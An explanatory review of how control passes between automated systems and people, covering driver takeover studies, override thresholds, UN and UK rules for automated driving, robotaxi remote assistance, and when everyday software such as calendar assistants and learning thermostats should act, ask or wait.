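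α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × distance error + k₂ × heading error, 1)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system reacts to the car being off the path or pointing the wrong way. Suppose k₁ is 0.4 per metre and the heading is perfect. Then α is 0.5 when the car is on the path, 0.3 when it is half a metre off, and zero at 1.25 metres, where all the authority goes back to the system.

Under this rule, even a perfect driver gets at most half of the authority during the transfer. When the transfer ends, α jumps to 1 no matter how well the driver is steering. The scheme therefore still ends with an abrupt switch, though a smaller one than usual if the driver is on the path. A designer could avoid this by letting the upper limit on α rise with time and by extending the transfer for a driver who is still off course.

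Shehmar and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation, using ten computer models in place of human drivers. They based the models on data from ten people who had earlier followed a set path in a driving simulator, which they used to estimate how heavily each person weighed different errors. The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h, and the transfer lasted from the third to the eighth second of each run.

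The sudden step gave the largest errors. In a double lane change, equal sharing reduced the total error by 10.64 per cent compared with the step. The adaptive version reduced it most, by 14.44 per cent, though it is unclear from the paper whether that is relative to the step or to equal sharing. In a single lane change, one modelled driver's steering input ranged from −2.0 to 1.9 with the step and from −0.9 to 0.9 with the adaptive version.

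This test favours schemes that leave the system on for longer. The error score includes the driver's own steering, so a driver who gets more help scores better almost automatically. The software also changed the weight given to errors in the driver model, and a car can't make that change in a real driver.

The most serious weakness is that the driver and the system always had the same target path. If a real driver swerved to avoid a motorcyclist that the system had not detected, the adaptive rule would treat the swerve as bad driving and give the system more authority. The scheme is promising when the system's path is known to be safe, but systems often request a takeover because they can't establish that. Shehmar and colleagues plan to test the scheme next with people driving during the transfers.

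### When it matters who started the transfer

Maggi and colleagues tested gradual transfers on people. They also compared transfers started by the car with those started by the driver, which most takeover experiments leave out.

Sixteen people drove on a simulated three-lane motorway with little traffic. Adaptive cruise control controlled the speed throughout, so only the steering passed between the car and the driver. Each of the 12 trials began with five minutes of automated driving, during which participants searched for an upward-pointing arrow among other arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In others, they had to take over without being asked once they had completed 280 searches. In both cases, they put their hands on the wheel and pressed a button to request control, with no time limit.

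The car then followed one of four strategies. The opening phase lasted two, seven or 15 seconds, after which the driver received a message to change lanes.

| Strategy | Opening phase | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No steering help | No steering help |
| Delayed | Strong lane keeping | No steering help |
| Delayed-assisted | Strong lane keeping | Resists a move towards a car in the blind spot |
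| Assisted | Lane departure assistance, which leaves the driver more authority | Resists a move towards a car in the blind spot |

After the lane change, drivers had full control of the steering for 15 seconds in every version.

Participants took an average of 9.51 seconds to re-engage when they started the transfer themselves, compared with 4.98 seconds when the car did. Maggi and colleagues timed driver-initiated transfers from the end of the arrow task and car-initiated transfers from the voice message. Both measurements ended when the driver pressed the button, so neither is a takeover time in the usual sense.

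The longer time is therefore not a sign of poor driving. Nobody was hurrying the drivers, and they also kept their hands on the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before asking for control. Maggi and colleagues think they were using the time to check the traffic and make sure they were ready. The difference in re-engagement time was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) in a sample of 16 people, which is a reason for caution.

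While the strong lane keeping was on, drivers applied 46 per cent more steering torque when they had started the transfer than when they had responded to the car's request. With weaker help or none, the two groups of trials hardly differed. Drivers who had decided to steer were pushing against a system that was still steering, while those who had responded to a request tended to let it continue. Maggi and colleagues suggest that people expected whichever party had started the transfer to be in charge of the steering.

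This explains why the system can help by retaining authority after a request. It keeps the car in its lane until the driver begins to steer properly. But the help needs to fade gradually. With the delayed strategy, which went from strong lane keeping to none, half of the participants varied more in their lane position after transfers started by the car. They had apparently left the steering to the system and then struggled when it stopped. The two strategies that kept some assistance during the lane change reduced the problem.

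When the driver starts the transfer, the same strong steering authority hinders them. There is good evidence that it makes drivers work harder. Maggi and colleagues conclude that it also damaged performance and comfort in these transfers, but the evidence for this is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Neither comfort ratings nor how much the car wandered after the lane change differed significantly between transfers started by the driver and those started by the car.

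Having the system's help for longer seemed to make the lane change safer, whoever had started the transfer. With an opening phase of 15 seconds, the crash rate was 50 per cent lower than with two seconds and 32.5 per cent lower than with seven. Drivers had a poor view of the traffic beside them in the simulator, so these crashes were probably more common than they would be in a real car with mirrors.

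Drivers' impressions did not reliably reflect what the system was doing. On average, they believed they had most of the authority, and they noticed no difference between the strategies, even though their steering changed with the system's strength.

These transfers also lacked the urgency that makes many drivers take over, since drivers could take the wheel calmly after finishing a set number of searches. A driver who has just seen a child near the road won't spend nine seconds getting ready, and any resistance from the system would matter far more.

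### Sharing the wheel or trading it

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested the more dangerous situation, in which the driver must correct a system that is steering towards a crash. They compared shared control with traded control, in which only one party steers at a time.

Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake. To complete each drive, they had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, which had oncoming traffic. At some point in every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

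In shared control, the driver's torque and the system's torque always acted together. In traded control, the system's authority fell to zero once the driver applied more than 0.2 N m. That authority began to return gradually after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for one second. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 0.2 N m is about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple.

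The table shows how driving differed with shared control. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the results typically varied.

| Measure | Shared compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Greatest torque the driver applied | 0.57 lower |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 more |
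| Average conflict between the two torques | No clear difference |

The reaction times partly reflect how the researchers measured them. In shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque first conflicted with the system's. In traded control, it began when authority passed to the driver. Someone with a firm grip on a shared wheel could register a reaction just by resisting its movement, before noticing the motorcyclist. The definition of a takeover also differed between the two modes. Time to collision is a better comparison because it meant the same thing in both, and on that measure shared control had a smaller but still useful advantage.

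Participants also rated shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The analysis behind these comparisons was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so they need repeating. Participants rated their responsibility as high in both modes.

The drivers' comments help explain the difference. Some liked having continuous access to the steering in shared control, and several found it hard to readjust after abrupt takeovers in traded control. In both modes, drivers felt that control was being taken away when the wheel pushed against their intentions. The more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, although in both modes the software followed a prerecorded path with no understanding of the driver.

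Across the drives, participants rated their feeling of control higher when they had reacted later to the failure. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having done something.

The experiment supports shared control for drivers who are already supervising and may have to correct a mistake. It is weaker evidence about traded control in general, because the researchers used a simple version with no warning sounds or takeover requests. The mistakes were also always the system's. George and colleagues want to study cases in which the automation has better information than the driver, such as when it has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

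### Pedal, button or steering wheel

A driver who wants control needs an input that is easy to find in a hurry. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared taking control by pressing a pedal, pressing a button on the steering wheel and turning the wheel. Thirty people used all three methods, each in a separate simulator drive in which they left one motorway and joined another. On the last drive, when ten people were using each method, they also met two crashed cars in a bend.

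The researchers told participants to take over only when the car asked them to, with a time budget of five seconds. Drivers took over before the request five times, and the results exclude those cases. The experiment therefore compares the inputs but doesn't show how drivers behave when they decide to override the system. The table gives the mean times.

| Input | Takeover time, leaving | Takeover time, joining | Takeover time, crash ahead | Smallest time to collision | Collisions |
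|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal | 1.61 s | 1.40 s | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 of 10 |
| Button | 1.55 s | 1.69 s | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 of 10 |
| Steering wheel | 2.66 s | 2.38 s | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 of 10 |

Drivers using the pedal or the wheel responded faster in the emergency than in ordinary driving, but those using the button responded more slowly. Braking is a familiar response to danger, and it slows the car as well as switching off the automation, whereas a driver who switches it off with the button still has to brake or steer afterwards. Ten drivers per method is too few to estimate crash rates, but the difference in takeover times fits this explanation.

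Twenty-six of the 30 participants preferred the pedals during the experiment, and all but one wanted them as a way to take over in their own car. Some wanted another method as well, which makes sense because the best response depends on the hazard. Karimi and colleagues cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which drivers who took over by braking then needed longer to change lanes and turned the wheel further than those who took over by steering.

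In Sun and colleagues' simulator, pressing the brake as an override passed the steering to the driver immediately. If a driver did this in a bend with both hands in their lap, nobody would be steering. It would be safer to let the driver take over the speed at once but keep the automatic steering on until the car detects hands on the wheel.

### How hard the driver should have to push

A steering override needs a force threshold because hands and rough roads constantly put small forces on the wheel. The system may disengage by accident if the threshold is too low, and drivers have to push hard against the system in an emergency if it is too high. The table compares three possible rules, using invented forces.

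| What happens | Override above 0.2 N m | Override above 2 N m for 0.2 s | Override above 5 N m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand rests on one side of the wheel (0.8 N m) | Releases by accident | Stays on | Stays on |
| The car hits a pothole (3 N m for 0.1 s) | Releases by accident | Stays on | Stays on |
| The driver steers around a cyclist (2.5 N m for 1 s) | Releases | Releases | Resists throughout |
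| The driver swerves hard (7 N m for 0.5 s) | Releases | Releases | Releases |

The middle rule handles all four cases because it depends on both the strength of the push and how long it lasts. The drawback is that a car at 110 km/h travels about six metres during the 0.2-second delay. A designer could let a very strong push override the system at once and apply the delay only to moderate ones.

An accidental release is most dangerous when the driver doesn't notice it, so the release needs a signal that the driver will hear or feel. A high threshold can make the steering torque jump when the system lets go. If the driver is pushing left with just over 5 N m and the system is pushing right with 3 N m, the total is about 2 N m to the left. When the system releases, the total rises to just over 5 N m, and the car may swerve across the next lane.

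Permanent shared control doesn't need an override threshold if the system's torque is firmly capped at a level any driver can overcome. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* also objects to all-or-nothing overrides because they give the impression that automation can replace the driver. But under shared control, drivers who are right still have to push against the system for as long as it steers differently, so a way to switch it off completely is still useful.

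A car could also vary the threshold with the situation, letting go easily when the driver is watching the road and has indicated, and resisting more when the driver is steering towards an occupied lane. But the driver would have to understand why the wheel had become stiff. In Maggi and colleagues' experiment, drivers struggled to understand the blind-spot resistance even after a 15-second opening phase, so the car would probably also need to show the hidden vehicle.

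The rule for switching automatic steering back on needs as much care as the rule for releasing it. In George and colleagues' traded control, the system began to take over again after one second without a firm push from the driver. If a driver steered around a motorcyclist and then relaxed, the car could turn back towards its original path while the motorcyclist was still alongside. Maggi and colleagues' simulator switched the automation back on when drivers took their hands off the wheel, which a startled driver might do by mistake. After an emergency override, it is safer to leave the automatic steering off until the driver deliberately turns it on again.

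## What happens when the driver does not respond

Some drivers don't take the wheel, perhaps because they are asleep, unconscious or too absorbed in a film to notice the chime. A level 3 car then has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which puts it in a safer state, usually by slowing it to a stop.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for what happens when the driver does not respond in countries that use UN vehicle approvals, which include Japan and most of Europe but not the United States. It covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

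### From the first chime to a stopped car

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway and its driver has fainted. Under Regulation 157, an unanswered takeover request would proceed as follows.

1. The car shows a message and adds a sound or a vibration. If a film is playing on the car's own screen, it stops.
2. Within four seconds, the request becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless something on the road requires it.
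3. After ten seconds at the earliest, and 306 metres, the car begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights.
4. If it can change lanes, it heads for the hard shoulder. It must wait another three seconds before starting to move over, unless it has as safe a gap as for an ordinary lane change or needs to hurry, for instance because the shoulder is about to end. During the lane change, the indicator replaces the hazard lights.
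5. It stops, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The system then switches itself off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move away without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the car has been restarted.

A severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, allows the car to skip the ten-second wait.

The request can also come well after the driver faints. A car may treat its driver as available for up to 30 seconds after the last signs of activity, such as blinking or moving the head. It must then give a warning, but it can wait another 15 seconds before making the request. The manoeuvre might begin 55 seconds after the driver loses consciousness, by which time the car has travelled 1.7 kilometres. The system keeps driving throughout, so the delay matters more for a driver who needs an ambulance than for other traffic.

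The rules for the stopping manoeuvre don't require the car to make an emergency call. Mercedes designed Drive Pilot to make one after the car stops, and to unlock the doors for rescuers. In new European cars, a serious crash triggers the automatic emergency call, so a gentle stop on the shoulder would not set it off.

### How early the car must ask

For an event the car can predict, such as its exit from the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres ahead, unless it slows down while it waits. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

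If something unexpected happens, the car must signal the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. Takeover experiments usually use a blocked lane, and in many of them the car hits the obstacle if the driver does nothing. But a car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. If it detects the vehicle seven seconds ahead at 120 km/h, it has 233 metres in which to stop, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 111 metres. It could therefore wait more than three seconds for the driver and still stop without emergency braking.

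The car in those experiments is therefore less capable than the regulation requires. In an approved car, an unanswered request should rarely end in a crash with the obstacle ahead. The greater danger may be that another vehicle hits the car from behind after it has stopped.

### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, drivers travelling at more than 70 mph never braked before hitting vehicles that were standing in a motorway lane. If a lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, a car that stands in it for ten minutes depends on about 170 drivers noticing it in time. Hazard lights help only if those drivers are watching the road.

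For this reason, a system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Slower systems may stop where they are. That is reasonable in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are also slow, but it becomes more dangerous if the jam clears while the car is still there.

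Reaching the shoulder has its own risks, because the car may have to cross a lane of moving traffic. Under the United Nations rules, a faster vehicle approaching from behind must be at least one second's travel away after an ordinary lane change, but only half a second away for a move towards the shoulder during the manoeuvre. At 80 km/h, that reduces the minimum gap from 22 metres to 11. Allowing the smaller gap means accepting a brief risk to avoid a longer one, which makes sense only if the car's rear sensors work well.

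Sometimes the car should not move at all. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying stopped in the lane would have obstructed traffic, but it would have been far safer for her. Cruise recalled its fleet the following month to change how the cars respond to collisions.

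### What counts as taking back control

A driver can end the request, or interrupt the manoeuvre, in three ways. One is to use the off switch, which must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring two buttons to be pressed at once. Another is to steer firmly enough, or to brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. The third is to take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

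If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car keeps steering and asks the driver to take over, whereas in Sun and colleagues' simulator this braking switched off the steering. The driver's braking takes priority over the system's speed control. When the system does switch off, it must not drop into ordinary lane centring, which could leave the driver unsure who is steering. It may gradually reduce its steering corrections while the driver gets used to the wheel.

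The attention check is less demanding. A driver passes it by looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, and can do that without noticing a motorcycle alongside. The off switch doesn't require the driver to look at either, so a driver can take control by pressing two buttons while still looking at a phone.

### Level 2 cars under Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers level 2 systems. The driver is responsible throughout, so there is legally no responsibility to hand back. The car must still respond when the driver stops paying attention, but the timing of its response serves a different purpose than it would in a handover.

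| | Regulation 157, level 3 | Regulation 171, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the warnings | The system needs the driver back, or the driver seems unavailable | The driver lets go of the wheel or looks away |
| The system reaches its limits | It keeps driving while it waits for the driver | It may stop assisting, if the driver can control the result |
| The car begins to stop by itself | No sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure | No later than 18 seconds after the driver looks away |
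| Changing lanes to stop | Required for systems that work above 60 km/h | Required on motorways if the system can propose or start lane changes |
| Afterwards | No reactivation until the car restarts | No reactivation until the car restarts, at least after repeated stops |

The 18 seconds is the sum of the longest delays the original 2024 text permits at each stage. At level 3, the ten-second minimum gives the driver time to prepare. At level 2, the 18-second maximum limits how long the car can travel with nobody watching the road, though at 110 km/h it would still cover 550 metres in that time.

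A level 2 system should warn the driver when it detects that it is approaching one of its limits. But it can't detect all of them, and manufacturers may declare some limits undetectable if they can justify that to the approval authority. The driver has to handle those. If a driver is looking at a phone when lane markings disappear, the car might not start an emergency stop until it has given all its warnings about the phone.

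### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor its performance on the road. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because new UN regulations usually come into force about six months after countries receive formal notice.

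Regulation 157 sets fixed times in seconds. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the manufacturer makes a documented case that the system is safe, including its fallback and its transfers to manual control. This lets manufacturers suit the timing to the car and the road, but two approved cars may give drivers different amounts of time.

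The new rules also distinguish features that need a person to take over from features that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that where a person is needed, the car must check that they are ready before it transfers control and must reach a safer state by itself if they don't respond. How the fallback should differ between the two kinds remains partly unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) records that experts recommended removing an explanation of those differences because the working group had not fully explored them.

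UN delegates have also been expanding what level 2 systems may do. In January, a working party endorsed rules allowing features the UN had restricted. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called the resulting technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). Under a proposal for the working party's May session, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads would not have to ask drivers to hold the wheel. Drivers using such a system would need longer to get their hands back on the wheel but would still be fully responsible for the car.

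### Who is responsible at each moment

National law determines who is responsible for what the car does. Under UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a person who could drive but has let an authorised system do so is the "user-in-charge". The system's takeover request, called a "transition demand", starts a transition period. Part 2 of the Act, UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets out when the user-in-charge can be guilty of a driving offence.

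| Moment | Position of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no request | Not liable for how it drives |
| The transition period is running | Still not liable |
| The period has ended without a response | Liable as the driver, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The person has taken over | Liable for their own driving, with some protection for what the car did before |

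This immunity covers only the way the car is driven. The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, so someone who is drunk can't rely on the system to drive them. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. An earlier Act, passed in 2018, deals separately with compensation for victims and makes the car's insurer responsible for it in the first instance.

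Most of this is not yet in use. The government can't authorise any car under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and a draft was still out for consultation in June (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The Act doesn't set a length for the transition period. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, the period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the government has asked for views on a minimum.

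Drivers of level 2 cars get no immunity, so it matters that they don't mistake their cars for self-driving ones. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, British marketing rules will clearly distinguish the two.

In Germany, by contrast, the person who switches on a level 3 system remains the driver in law, under the Road Traffic Act as amended in 2017. They may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay. They must do so when the system issues a takeover request, and also when obvious circumstances show that it should no longer be driving. If a tyre burst and the system issued no request, a British user-in-charge would still be immune, but a German driver who ignored the noise might be at fault.

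### Blame for someone who is not yet ready

Legal responsibility passes to the driver in an instant, but the driver takes longer to regain awareness of the road. Suppose the transition period is ten seconds and a driver takes the wheel after six, having seen the car in front but not the motorcycle beside them. Two seconds later, they change lanes and hit the motorcycle. The system has handed over control as designed, and the driver faces prosecution. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

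The Act partly addresses this by requiring the car to keep driving safely for the whole period and to deal safely with a driver who never responds, so drivers don't have to take over before they have looked around. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds gives up seven seconds of immunity that they could have spent checking the mirrors. But drivers would need to know this, and a loud, escalating alarm encourages them to take over immediately.

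The law also protects a driver who takes over when the car is already in a dangerous situation. If the car was following a lorry far too closely when it handed over control, and a collision results, the driver is not liable as long as they reacted as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably could in the circumstances. This deals with the worst version of the objection, that the system could create an emergency and leave a person to take the blame.

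It does much less for the driver who hit the motorcycle, because the car had done nothing wrong and the fatal decision was the driver's own. A court might take the recent handover into account, but the Act provides no grace period after it. This gap matters because drivers can steer unsteadily for up to 15 seconds after taking over. A technical remedy would probably be better. A car that kept monitoring the blind spot and resisted the lane change could prevent the collision, whereas a grace period would only change who is punished for it.

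Another difficulty is that a British driver who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out. Few people could do that from memory. Regulation 157 requires cars to record interactions between the driver and the system, and those records would be the best evidence, if the driver can get them.

### Why so few cars have this fallback

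These protections matter to very few drivers, because Mercedes and BMW have pulled back from level 3 for now, citing too little benefit to customers and weak demand. Mercedes is turning to hands-free level 2 instead.

The fallback rules suggest a reason beyond the ones the manufacturers give. A level 3 car must be able to operate without its driver's help for at least ten seconds, and the driver may never respond. During that time, the car has to drive, avoid collisions and, at higher speeds, reach the shoulder. The manufacturer must therefore build much of what a level 4 car needs but can sell only the limited freedom of level 3. With a level 2 system, the manufacturer can offer assistance on far more roads and leave the hardest moments to the driver. Customers get a more useful product, but they lose the guaranteed time to prepare to take over and, in Britain, the legal immunity.

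### Cars that never hand back to the occupant

Driverless taxis avoid the problem of an unready driver because the passenger never has to drive. When a Waymo car encounters something its software can't interpret, it can send a request for advice to remote staff. Waymo explained in May 2024 that these staff might tell the car which lanes are closed or suggest a path around an obstruction. They don't steer or brake, and the car's software remains in control and can reject their suggestions.

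A remote adviser has to understand an unfamiliar street through cameras, but doesn't have to recover the feel of the steering. Remote advice is safe only if the car can wait for an answer. A taxi can wait for help with a confusing set of cones, but it has to respond by itself when a child runs into the road.

Waiting also causes trouble when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for a reply stood still and added to the congestion.

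If 100 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the staff have 50 minutes of work per hour, which two people can easily handle. If a power cut raises that to ten requests per car, the staff have more than eight hours of work every hour. An operator could keep more staff on call, but it would do better to reduce how much help cars need in situations that affect all of them at once.

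The law can at least make clear who must deal with the problem. Under the UK Parliament Act, journeys without a user-in-charge will need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, including those a passenger can't solve, such as a taxi that has stopped in front of a fire engine. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) therefore includes interaction with the emergency services among its criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in London.

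## When everyday software should act, ask or wait

A calendar program can usually wait all day without harming anyone, unlike a driverless taxi, which can block a street while it waits for advice. If software on a phone, a computer or a living-room wall acts at the wrong moment, it usually causes annoyance, lost money or lost work.

As in driving, people stop checking software that is nearly always right, and they may not be able to tell which mode it is in. A thermostat may be following a schedule, learning a new one or saving energy because its sensor has detected nobody at home, and the room can feel the same in all three cases.

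Everyday software mostly doesn't involve the physical danger of driving or the need to react within seconds. A user can often ignore an offer of help or undo a mistake later. A level 3 car must ask the driver to take over before it reaches its limit, but software may do better not to interrupt at all. Software can also offer help far more often than a car asks the driver to take over. Forty interruptions a day at 15 seconds each take up ten minutes.

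### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for when software should act without being told to. In a mixed-initiative program, either the user or the software can start a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and could then fill in an appointment.

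The user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and the software either acts or waits, which gives four outcomes. Each has a utility, u, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The two sides are equal at the threshold:

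p* = C / (B + C)

Horvitz measures utility from 0 to 1, but only the differences between utilities matter, so seconds of the user's time work just as well. The table gives invented times for a calendar assistant, including times for asking first.

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 10 s to check the entry | 20 s to delete it |
| Software waits | 70 s to make the entry by hand | 0 s |
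| Software asks | 15 s to say yes and check the entry | 5 s to say no |

Acting saves 60 seconds when the user wants the appointment and wastes 20 when they don't. If the software could only act or wait, it should act when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is above 20/80, or 25 per cent.

Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than doing what the user wants, so it is usually best when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle of the range. Applying the formula to each pair of options gives two new thresholds for this probability. Asking is better than waiting above 5/60, or about 8 per cent, and acting is better than asking above 15/20, or 75 per cent. The assistant should therefore ignore a newsletter at 2 per cent, ask about "we should have lunch soon" at 40 per cent, and fill in the entry for "lunch on Thursday at one?" at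 90 per cent.

If the assistant also sends an invitation to everyone named in the email, and withdrawing an unwanted one takes ten minutes, the threshold for acting instead of waiting rises from 25 to 91 per cent. The threshold for acting instead of asking rises from 75 to just over 99 per cent. Asking is still better than waiting above about 8 per cent, so the software should ask in almost every case where it might help. The same reasoning supports permission prompts in computer agents.

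The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, while a user in a hurry loses more if the software fails to help. If a question breaks someone's concentration and loses them another minute, asking takes 75 seconds in total, even when they want the appointment. Making the entry by hand would be faster, so the software should save the question for a break.

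LookOut waited longer to make its offer when a message was long, because data from several users showed that people spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, before they were ready for the calendar. If the user ignored the offer, it disappeared. If the program couldn't identify a day, it opened the most relevant week instead of guessing the day.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. If only one message in 20 in a real inbox calls for it, a program that still assumed half did would estimate p at 75 per cent when the true figure was about 14 per cent. LookOut could reduce such errors by continuing to learn from its user. The paper gives a sound method for making the decision but doesn't test whether LookOut saved anyone time.

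### A thermostat that learned without asking

The first Nest thermostat, released in October 2011, acted on its guesses about what people wanted. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a heating and cooling timetable from the temperature changes people made. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature after about two hours without movement near the device. People had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary.

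Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 American households with a Nest thermostat. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed and how they reacted to the thermostat. Each week, these households uploaded screenshots of the schedule and the record of when the heating or cooling had run.

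Most participants liked the Nest overall, largely because its display and phone app were much better than their old thermostats. They disagreed about how well it learned their preferences. Yang and Newman list nine people, many with regular schedules, who found that it remembered their settings well enough, and eight who found that the learning worked badly. One man had lowered the temperature for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat, and the thermostat then treated the change as a daily preference. He said, "I can't train it to make different assumptions," and was considering removing it.

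The temperature setting alone can't show whether a change is for a guest or is a new habit. By Horvitz's rule, a question such as "just for today?" looks worthwhile, since it takes a few seconds to answer and could prevent days of discomfort. Yang and Newman similarly propose letting people flag exceptions that the thermostat should not learn. They add that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. The thermostat could instead ask just before it repeats the change.

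Few participants understood how the thermostat learned, which made it hard to correct. Some deleted small, pointless changes from the schedule. One man erased the whole schedule and then made no more than three adjustments a day, so that the thermostat would have less to memorise. He later deleted some temporary settings, found that the learning had stopped, and assumed it was his fault.

Another man was working at home when Auto-Away let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He turned the feature off but still walked past the sensor every hour for six hours, in case Auto-Away was still active. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day while he was out. In a home, this kind of mode confusion causes discomfort and higher bills.

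Once the schedule had settled, most people paid less attention to it and to the energy record. This became a problem when the automation failed. One woman discovered during the hottest week that Auto-Away had not worked for several days. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because the feature failed to switch on while they were out. Others had made corrections that achieved little, and one household had given up the thermostat altogether.

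The participants were unusually willing users, so less enthusiastic households might give up sooner. They had paid $249 for their thermostats when an ordinary programmable one cost $30 to $40, and they tended to be affluent and keen on technology. Eighteen of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men.

Many participants doubted that the Nest saved energy, but the study did not measure savings independently. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a report on a field pilot in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, found significant savings on average, though they varied widely between homes. A thermostat can therefore save energy on average even if its learning frustrates some owners.

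### Guidelines on timing, correction and change

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 short guidelines. Horvitz was on the team, and eight of the guidelines correspond to principles in the 1999 paper.

Eleven members of the team tested a draft of 20 guidelines on 13 products and features, then cut the list to 18. Next, 49 people with experience in interface design or research each examined one feature of a popular product, such as an email filter or a route planner, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. Together they covered 20 products. Of the 785 responses left after the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 313 described a guideline being followed, 277 described one being broken, and the rest were neutral or judged the guideline irrelevant. Finally,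 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for all but one.

This is good evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in many kinds of product. It doesn't show that following them makes products better, because nobody measured how well users did with products that followed them.

Under the guideline on timing, designers should consider the user's current task before the software acts or interrupts. One participant's example was an email program that sent notifications about unimportant messages. Others thought the guideline didn't apply to their product because the product responded only to requests. The guideline therefore matters most for software that offers help unasked.

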